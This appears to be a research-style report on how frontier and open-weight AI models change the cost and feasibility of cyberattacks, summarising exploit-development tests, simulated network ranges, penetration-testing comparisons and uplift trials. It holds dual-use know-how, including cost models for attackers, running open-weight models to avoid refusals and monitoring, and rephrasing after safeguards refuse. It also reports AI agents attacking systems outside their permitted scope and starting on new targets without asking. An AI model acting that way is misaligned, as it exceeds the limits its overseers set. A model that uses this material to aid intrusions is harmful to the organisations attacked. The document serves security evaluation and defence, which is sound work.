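An attacker can spend more on computing power by making more attempts or by letting each attempt run longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, studied longer attempts with Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain cost twice as much as the one before. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. At that limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

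Longer attempts lower the expected cost per success only while a 10 per cent larger budget raises the success rate by more than a tenth of its current value. Beyond that point, the cost rises. AISI and Irregular saw this fall and rise in their data on difficult challenges. Very short runs rarely succeed, while very long ones waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with a limit of 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with a limit of 50 million. If every run used all its tokens, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and about 167 million at the higher one. Short runs would use fewer tokens per success, but they would mostly solve the same easy tasks again. Some tasks need a long run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last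 Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Agents generally need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI roughly estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. At the $1 per million that Heelan paid, a billion tokens cost $1,000, so a week of expert work might cost a few thousand dollars. That is not clearly cheaper than a specialist's wages, but an attacker can buy a hundred such weeks at once without finding a hundred specialists who are willing to commit crimes.

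Extra spending helps some models more than others. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, found that the model was still making progress on The Last Ones at the limit of 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Mythos Preview and found that it levelled off within that limit, after completing most of the steps on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but after completing few of the steps, presumably because the rest were too hard for it. On AISI's shorter tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The newer models also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so a given result can become cheaper even if token prices don't fall.

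### When an attack pays

For a criminal the cost of an exploit matters only in relation to what it brings in. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model: the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Separating that cost into labour and computing, and the profit into income and operating costs, gives the condition

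N × (s × V − o) > L + C

Here N is the number of organisations attacked, s is the share that pay, V is the average payment, and o is the cost of operating against each organisation, including finding a way to deliver the exploit, staying unnoticed, negotiating and laundering the money. L is the labour cost of making the exploit, and C is the computing cost, which for repeated attempts is c/p.

Suppose one in 50 of the organisations attacked pays $50,000, so that each attack brings in $1,000 on average, and each attack costs $600 to carry out. The gang then makes an average of $400 per attack before paying for the exploit. If an expert charges $40,000 for the exploit, the gang has to attack more than 100 organisations to make a profit. If a model makes the exploit for $1,000 in computing, as in the earlier example, plus $3,000 for somebody to set up the work and check it, the gang has to attack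 only 11.

So L shrinks, C grows by much less, and products with few users become worth attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues predicted this effect in May 2025. They argued that attackers had concentrated on popular software because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is easier to make than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. At the time, they thought models could handle only simple flaws in obscure programs. Later results with Mythos Preview extend their argument to much harder targets.

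But if operations cost $1,100 per organisation instead of $600, the gang loses $100 on every attack even if the exploit is free. The thieves who had more stolen passwords than they could use were in this position.

Models may also reduce operating costs. The same 2025 paper tested them on half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, as a stand-in for stolen data. A model found twice as many passwords as a conventional search tool, with fewer false alarms. It cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, but an attacker who could make more than about 40 cents from each password would still profit from using the model. Reading a victim's files to decide what to demand is part of o, so models could shift both sides of the condition in the attacker's favour. The experiment does not cover the parts of o that involve moving money.

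The condition is of little use for a state gathering intelligence, because V has no dollar value for it. Such a state has a budget and a list of targets, and cheaper exploits let it attack more of them for the same money.

### Targets that nobody can rehearse against

An attacker can develop an exploit against a copy of the software and fail many times without anyone noticing. But much of the rest of an intrusion has to happen on the victim's network. Heelan lists getting in, moving between machines, keeping access and taking data out as tasks where a wrong step can end the operation. He says his experiment provides less information about these tasks.

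A small change to the formula shows why money helps less here. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance that defenders notice and shut the attacker out. If neither happens, the attacker can try again with the same odds. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 29 per cent, however many tokens they can afford. A better model or a more careful operator could raise that figure.

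AISI notes that its tests with The Last Ones used a simulated network with no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how success would grow with tokens on a well-monitored network. They better reflect the many real networks that nobody monitors.

According to Irregular, how much price matters depends on who is attacking. A state group attacking one sensitive system may get only a few tries, so its chance of success per try matters more than the price. A criminal group attacking hundreds of companies can accept detection at most of them. Each company that detects the group will cut off its access, and the exploit may stop working once a defender reports it, but the group can keep attacking other companies in the meantime.

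Heelan suggests an indirect way to tell when models can handle this kind of work. The engineers who keep companies' large live systems running also have to avoid irreversible mistakes, such as deleting a customer database. If firms start selling agents that fully replace these engineers, the same models could probably operate inside a victim's network. Heelan knew of no such product in January 2026.

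### Whether the side that spends more wins

Defenders can buy tokens too. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) argues that to secure a system, its owner must spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. Breunig compares this to cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. Cleverness doesn't help with the puzzle, so whoever does more computation wins more often.

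Breunig took the idea from AISI's April results and priced one 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones at $12,500. That is $125 per million tokens, far more than the roughly $1 per million that Heelan paid for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview is a more expensive model, but Breunig probably also priced every token at the rate for newly written text. In a long run, most tokens are text that the model rereads at each step, and developers charge much less for those. In Heelan's hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 processed 50 million tokens in about three hours, or more than 4,000 a second, which is too fast for it to have written them all. The real price of an attempt was probably much lower for both attackers and defenders.

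antirez rejects the comparison itself. With enough computation, somebody is certain to solve a cryptocurrency puzzle. A model that cannot understand a flaw will never find it. On this view the winner is whoever gets the better model first, and a defender with a large budget and a weaker model could still lose. That makes access to the best models at least as important as money.

Even when both sides use the same model, a defender can outspend the attacker and still miss a flaw that the attacker finds. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and each $20 run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given one. The defender pays for 1,000 runs and fixes everything they turn up, and then the attacker pays for 1,000 runs. The attacker has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If the defender pays for 3,000 runs instead, for $60,000, the attacker's chance drops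 to 27 per cent. The defender has to find all ten flaws because the attacker needs only one. Irregular makes the same point about whole organisations, which have to defend everything because attackers can concentrate on the weakest part.

The example also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw immediately, leaving no patch gap. During such a gap, a fix can help attackers.

Defenders can share the cost of finding flaws, an advantage the arithmetic leaves out. One company's search of an open-source library protects everybody who updates it, and Breunig argues that companies should therefore rely more on shared libraries rather than have models write private replacements. Attackers will also spend more on a library that thousands of companies use. How much more depends on what an exploit is worth, and Breunig expects that value to set the defender's budget. By this reasoning, if exploits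 for a firewall sell for $100,000, its maker should spend more than that on looking for them first. A large manufacturer could easily afford this, but the volunteers who maintain many open-source projects would need somebody else to pay.

### Running a very large model without a host

Most of these prices are for hosted models, whose developers can refuse a customer. An attacker who wants to avoid being refused has to run an open-weight model, and the first obstacle is memory. The weights of the largest open-weight models consist of about a trillion numbers, called parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. Storing them less precisely, at half a byte each, reduces this to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is working on.

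Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them per token. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but the computer still has to hold all the weights because the next token may use different ones.

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has just enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. In 2025 such a server cost several hundred thousand dollars and drew about 10 kilowatts. A cheaper, slower option was an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which sold for about $10,000 and could hold a compressed version of a somewhat smaller model. At perhaps 20 tokens a second, it would need about 14 hours to write a million tokens, plus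 time to read any long files. That might be fast enough to develop one exploit, but it is too slow for hundreds of attempts.

Renting removes most of the upfront cost. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, the eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. The customer needs an account and a way to pay, and only some providers check who the customer is. Some companies also run open-weight models for others and charge by the token. This costs even less for occasional use, but the attacker's requests then go through the company's computers, where the company can monitor them.

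Renting a server is good value only if it is kept busy. If it handles 5,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous runs, including text the model rereads, a million tokens cost about $1.33. That is close to what Heelan paid for Opus 4.5, although a weaker open-weight model may need more attempts for the same result. Running one attempt at a time would leave most of the server idle and raise the price per token several times over. Somebody must also install the model, keep it running and divide the work among its copies, which takes ordinary engineering skill but no knowledge of exploits.

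At that speed, one server processes about 430 million tokens a day, enough for 14 attempts of the length Heelan allowed. A criminal group could pay for that out of a single ransom. A state with a thousand such servers could make 14,000 attempts a day, but would need many targets to make use of them.

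## Controlled tests: what models do alone and in unskilled hands

A criminal group that can pay for hundreds of attempts still needs somebody to set them up, and in Heelan's experiment an expert did this. Researchers have tested how much of that expertise an attacker still needs by letting models work alone, comparing them with professionals and, less often, giving them to beginners. Most of these tests measure whether a model or its user can build an exploit or get through a network that nobody is guarding. They provide much weaker evidence about attacks on an organisation that is watching for intruders.

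### Exploits from patches

In the n-day study by Xiao and colleagues, the models worked without human help once a run had started. Six Anthropic models each had three tries at each of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.5, caused a crash for two of the flaws, and Mythos Preview did so for 14. The models then had three tries at turning each crash into an exploit. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally reach. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none.

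Windows was harder because its source code is secret. The team chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview caused a crash for 18 of them and built a full chain from limited access to complete control for eight. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, often caused a crash but never completed a full chain. Opus 4.8 caused a crash for 15 flaws and came close to a full chain in several runs.

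Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and one of its full exploit chains used a flaw with the lowest rating. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers find worth attempting. If so, companies that use the ratings to decide which fixes can wait may be delaying the wrong fixes.

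The team concludes that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". The study supports the claim about speed better than the claim about expertise, because no such operator took part. Security researchers chose flaws whose exploits a program could check. They ran tools to reconstruct Windows code and identify what a patch changed, and they wrote scripts to copy the model's code to a test machine and report how it crashed. Much of this work is reusable, and a model could probably do some of it, but the experiment did not measure that. The Firefox test also ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, so a real attacker would need another exploit to escape the browser's sandbox.

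The results for the weaker models are already out of date as a guide to what the public can use. In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the two exploits Opus 4.6 had built in several hundred attempts cost about $4,000. They wrote that the gap between models' skill at finding flaws and at exploiting them was unlikely to last, and Mythos Preview largely closed it a month later. By September, OpenAI had announced a model for general release that it said scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building (*GPT-6 Astra*).

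### Simulated company networks

AISI's ranges also test the later stages of an intrusion. The Last Ones, a simulated company network, has an expert-designed chain of 32 steps that starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain, in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six of ten, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily account for the difference between three and six. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that four publicly available hosted models had also completed The Last Ones by August, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

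AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access to the network. It would not say the same of well-defended systems, partly because the designers of the test network, The Last Ones, had deliberately built a route through it. A model that keeps searching such a network will eventually look in the right place, whereas a real network may have no route that the attacker can find.

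AISI's next range, Zero Energy, removed this advantage. Its network has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute's accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the design went through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 of 12, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the other run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

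The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, so failed attempts added nothing to the cost of a success. Twelve runs is a small sample, and by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could be as high as 25 per cent, but a success would still cost only a few hundred dollars at that rate.

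Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. Nobody was defending the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. It is hard to tell how much the mistake mattered. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, that access alone did not make the network easy. But without it, the two newer models might have taken longer or sometimes failed.

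Zero Energy does show that a user no longer has to know the route. Nobody, including AISI, had planted one for the models to find, and both models did original security research along the way. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised AISI on its harder ranges, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

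### Ten professionals on a live network

A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a real network, a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The team paid ten penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission and report what they find. Each tester got a student-level account and up to ten hours. The team also ran ARTEMIS, a harness it had built, on the same network with the same instructions. In ARTEMIS, one model directs a changing group of other models, and a separate part checks findings before submitting them. The team scored each valid finding for difficulty and severity.

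The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It ran a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. The other version, which ran only GPT-5, beat five of the professionals. It also submitted 11 findings, but only six were valid.

The paper's summary gives a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, against $60 for a professional. But the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, and the version that placed second cost $59 an hour. Neither figure includes the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them. An attacker would care less about damage and could do without that researcher.

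ARTEMIS made some errors that hardly any professional would make. It reported logging in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten testers found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical pages, missed this and moved on after submitting some minor faults in the same product. But working through text commands let it break into an old server that none of the testers could attack, because their browsers would not open its page.

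The team then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. Lin and colleagues infer that ARTEMIS was worse at noticing a promising target than at attacking one. At least with the models of 2025, only a skilled user could make up for that weakness.

The harness made a large difference too. GPT-5 beat only two of the professionals when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and the models in two other harnesses found nothing because they refused the task. So part of ARTEMIS's performance came from the security researchers who had worked out how to organise the job. They then published the harness, so others can use that part of their expertise for free.

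The comparison is weaker evidence about exploit development than its setting might suggest. The human testers mostly got in through outdated servers, weak or default passwords and badly written web forms, as many real intruders do, and none of these methods resembles building an exploit for an up-to-date browser.

### Prompts from a beginner

In 2025 the security company Forescout tested whether an inexperienced attacker could use any of 50 models to find and exploit new flaws. Of these models, 55 per cent failed to find a known flaw in a short piece of code, and 93 per cent failed to build an exploit. Only three helped to produce a reliable exploit, and only with a good deal of work from the researcher, who had to carry out the models' instructions by hand.

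A year later the company repeated the tasks with eight models, using prompts a beginner might write. This time the models ran as agents that could execute commands themselves. All eight found both flaws. Four built the simpler exploit, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also built the harder one.

The failure rates of 93 per cent in 2025 and 50 per cent in 2026 are not directly comparable. The 50 models of 2025 included weak ones that criminals advertised on underground forums, while Forescout picked the eight of 2026 for their good results elsewhere. One of the eight, GPT-5.3-Codex, counted as a failure only because it refused to write exploits. The exploit tasks were also small programs from a training game, with textbook flaws. Claude gives better evidence of progress, since it went from needing a person at every step to building both exploits alone. Gemini 3 Pro, however, failed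 at an exploit that its predecessor had built with a researcher's help, and Forescout suspects the lack of help was the reason. In some runs the model turned to fixing a small typing error it had made and never returned to its plan.

Forescout then tested the models on real software, an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. Each model had five runs to find a flaw that would let an attacker take over the device. Opus 4.6 found such a flaw in three of its five runs, including a flaw that Forescout's own analysts had missed, and produced false alarms in the other two. Kimi K2.5, which had built both exploits in the game, produced only false alarms.

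A beginner would have trouble telling real flaws from false alerts. When Forescout ran a specialised security harness on the latest version of OpenNDS, it raised 72 alerts and rejected 66 itself. The researchers then had another agent try to trigger the remaining six on a working copy of the program, and four turned out to be false. Such a check can be automated, but someone who doesn't know it is necessary might spend days attacking a flaw that isn't there.

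Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that engineers at the company with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Because these users lacked the skill themselves, the account is more relevant than a test in which an expert writes the prompt a beginner might use. But engineers at an AI company can program, know how to direct a model and have specialists nearby. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues also don't report how many nights produced nothing.

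### Trials with and without a model

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much access to AI changes what people can do (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). To measure it, they have to compare people who have a model with similar people who don't.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which AISI commissioned from RAND, reports the trial that comes closest to the question. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with a technical background, attempted three attack chains of increasing difficulty, which included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

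The models made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain. On the easiest chain, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a model. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, and the researchers think the models helped them more with getting started and keeping going than with the attack itself.

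A statistically insignificant result in a trial of this size is weak evidence that models don't help. If there were 40 novices in each group and about 30 per cent finished, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points either way, so a true effect of 18 points could easily go undetected. Safeguards also hindered the participants who had a model. Half of them met refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to ask at least three more times.

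RAND soon found evidence that this result was out of date. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

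The change came partly from the models and partly from having an agent carry out the work. A novice using a chatbot has to understand each suggestion, carry it out and describe what went wrong, whereas an agent does all of that itself. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve the challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test the agent with novices. The people who wrote the simple prompts knew what a solution looked like and could tell a stuck process from a slow one.

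Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 experienced penetration testers, paired them by level of experience and randomly gave one of each pair a model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running in Claude Code. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network, whose internal machines were behind a firewall and could be reached only through the machines that faced the internet. Thirteen of the 20 testers with the model reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The model cost about 5 per cent of what each tester was paid.

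The same model working alone did not get in. It produced 22 valid findings and outscored the average unassisted tester, but it kept attacking one web application that led no further. One tester, whose model had also stalled on that application, got in by telling it to go back to another. Twelve of the 13 testers who succeeded with the model used that second application. Persistence also mattered. When the model reported that it had run out of options, one tester told it to keep looking and it broke through. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

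Telling a model to try something else does not take years of training, and a better harness could do some of it automatically. The two OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy needed no such steering. Yu and colleagues also ran the model alone only once, and it was a low-cost model. But all 40 participants had done penetration testing before, and only one in each group was in the lowest of four categories of experience. The trial shows that a model helps people who already have some skill, although the highest individual score went to a tester without one. It did not test people with no skill.

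The other evidence on beginners is thin and contradictory. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that experienced teams gained from the agents but less-skilled ones did worse. RAND's figures, if anything, suggest the opposite. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* calls the results possibly the largest controlled dataset of their kind. But teams apparently chose which category to enter, so the weak teams that used agents may have differed from those that didn't. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed its main subject, a student without hacking experience, through almost a year of exercises with an AI agent. The study can show how one beginner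 learned, but a single case can't establish how much of the learning was due to the agent.

### What a trial of exploit development would have to measure

No good trial has yet tested whether beginners can develop exploits with the agents of 2026. RAND's trial came closest, but it used chatbots and prepared challenges. A better trial would use real products with recent fixes, as Xiao and colleagues did, and count an exploit only if it worked on a clean machine.

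A useful test would give the same agent to beginners and experts, and also run it alone from one standard prompt. This would now be more informative than comparing beginners with and without an agent, because nearly all of those without one would fail. If experts succeeded no more often than beginners, skill would no longer matter for that task. If beginners did no better than the agent alone, they would be contributing only the request and the money.

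The tasks would have to be of the right difficulty to reveal a difference between users. RAND's harder chains could not have done so, because they were too hard for people in 2025 and too easy for agents a few months later. The trial would also need enough participants. If 10 per cent of beginners and 30 per cent of experts succeeded with the agent, it would need about 62 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Finding 62 exploit writers with eight hours to spare would not be easy if DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees are right that only thousands exist.

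Such a trial should also record how much participants spend in total, including on failed runs, how long they take to install the tools, and how often they mistake a false alarm for a success. It would have to run once with safeguards on and once with them off, because a beginner may give up when a model refuses, while an expert can often rephrase the request or do that step by hand.

### Success against defenders

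Even a perfect trial of this kind would stop at the exploit. Almost none of the tests so far include defenders who might notice what the attacker does next. The university's IT staff knew about the ARTEMIS study and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. They did so for the professionals too, so the ranking is fair, but the study doesn't show how many contestants would have lasted ten hours against staff trying to stop them.

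Irregular has separately tested models' ability to avoid detection. On its shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited vulnerabilities every time, compared with 85 per cent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, the two models scored 52 and 51 per cent. Exploit skill improved from one model to the next while stealth barely changed, though this is only one company's set of tasks and one pair of models.

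Models can make attacks easier to detect by probing everything they come across. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 testers with a model attacked or scanned systems outside the area they had permission to test, 505 times in total. Two of the 20 testers without a model did so, eight times in total. In some cases the model found a new part of the network and started on it without asking. Criminals have no permitted area to stay within, but the same behaviour would give a security team more to notice.

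Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. They point out that defenders also gain from AI, which tests of attack alone don't measure. They concede that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill, so the same model could look harmless against one security team and dangerous against another.

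## Comparative tests: how far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Most of the strongest results so far came from hosted models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange. Attackers whom OpenAI or Anthropic refuses have to use open-weight models, so what they can do depends on how good the best open-weight models are now and how long these take to catch up with the best hosted ones.

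### Turning scores into months

Testers usually give both kinds of model the same tasks, find the earliest hosted model that did at least as well as the open-weight one, and count the time between the two release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The first hosted model to reach the same score, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published better weights in the 29 days since Kimi's release.

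Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Moonshot took 64 days to catch up. The 93 days are the age of the best freely available ability on one particular day, and that age increases until someone publishes something better.

The measured gap also depends on which release dates are compared. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October, before anyone could download it. Developers of hosted models also have them before customers do, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. A gap in months also doesn't show how much less capable an attacker's open-weight model is, because that depends on how much hosted models improved during those months.

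### The first estimates, in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier hosted ones. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and breaking weak cryptography. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of it, 19 for three to ten years and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

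At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier, although the expert level had only eight tasks, a small sample. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider on AISI's simulated networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and could not tell whether a stalled model lacked a particular skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

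DeepSeek V4-Pro falls outside the estimated lag of four to seven months. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hosted models even when new. So the estimate describes GLM-5.2, which is reasonable because an attacker can download whichever model is best.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use at their developers' advertised prices:

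| Open-weight model, and the hosted model it matched on short tasks | Network attack using 100 million tokens | Short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 | $46, $85 | $6.12, $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus 4.5 | $1.19, $85 | $0.28, $12.50 |

An attacker could run about 45 short tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Both models solved these tasks every time, so the price difference does not show that a cheaper model could make up for being weaker by making more attempts.

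CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6. But both institutes were comparing it with models from February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

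### ExploitBench and the models of the summer

A first test of that came later in July, when the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, mainly on ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built this benchmark from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model is given a vulnerability and has to turn it into an exploit. ExploitBench records how far it gets: reaching the faulty code, causing a crash, reading and changing memory it should not touch, taking over the program's flow, and finally running code of its own choosing.

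Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 had scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3's score came entirely from the earlier stages. It did not reach the last stage for any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading US models reached it for 20 on average, a difference far too large to be chance.

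The best US models got through an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and GLM-5.2 only 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI did not express this gap in months. Converting the difference of 44 percentage points into a length of time requires knowing when a hosted model first scored 32 per cent. The US models ran with their safeguards disabled.

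Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to the developer's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it came behind only those two among the models Z.AI tested. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 September CAISI described it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The study, conducted at Anthropic, which sells a competing hosted model, also concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself.

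Irregular's result was more modest, with GLM-5.3 succeeding in three of 13 attack scenarios. With so few scenarios, its success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 54 per cent. Estimating how many months it trails a hosted model would also require that model's results on the same 13 scenarios.

### Why Epoch's gap looks longer

In October the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail hosted ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which appears to contradict AISI's estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this figure on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests into one scale. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best hosted models in October scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

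GPT-5.4 came out in March and GPT-5.5 in April. Those dates are six to seven months before October, when Barry published the estimate, but only four to five months before August, when Z.AI released GLM-5.3. Epoch apparently counted back from the day of publication, as Raschka did to get 93 days. Counting from the model's release, as AISI does, the same scores give four to five months, well within AISI's range. (Z.AI held back the weights at first, so the wait for a model that anyone could download was somewhat longer.)

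Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. A difference of two or three points may therefore mean little, yet it would change the result of this comparison by a month.

### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch also tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 in practice. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used the patch gap in Firefox. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

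According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version came out. Its first instruction was to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and after that it worked without help. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which code changes repaired security flaws. It also chose which flaws to exploit.

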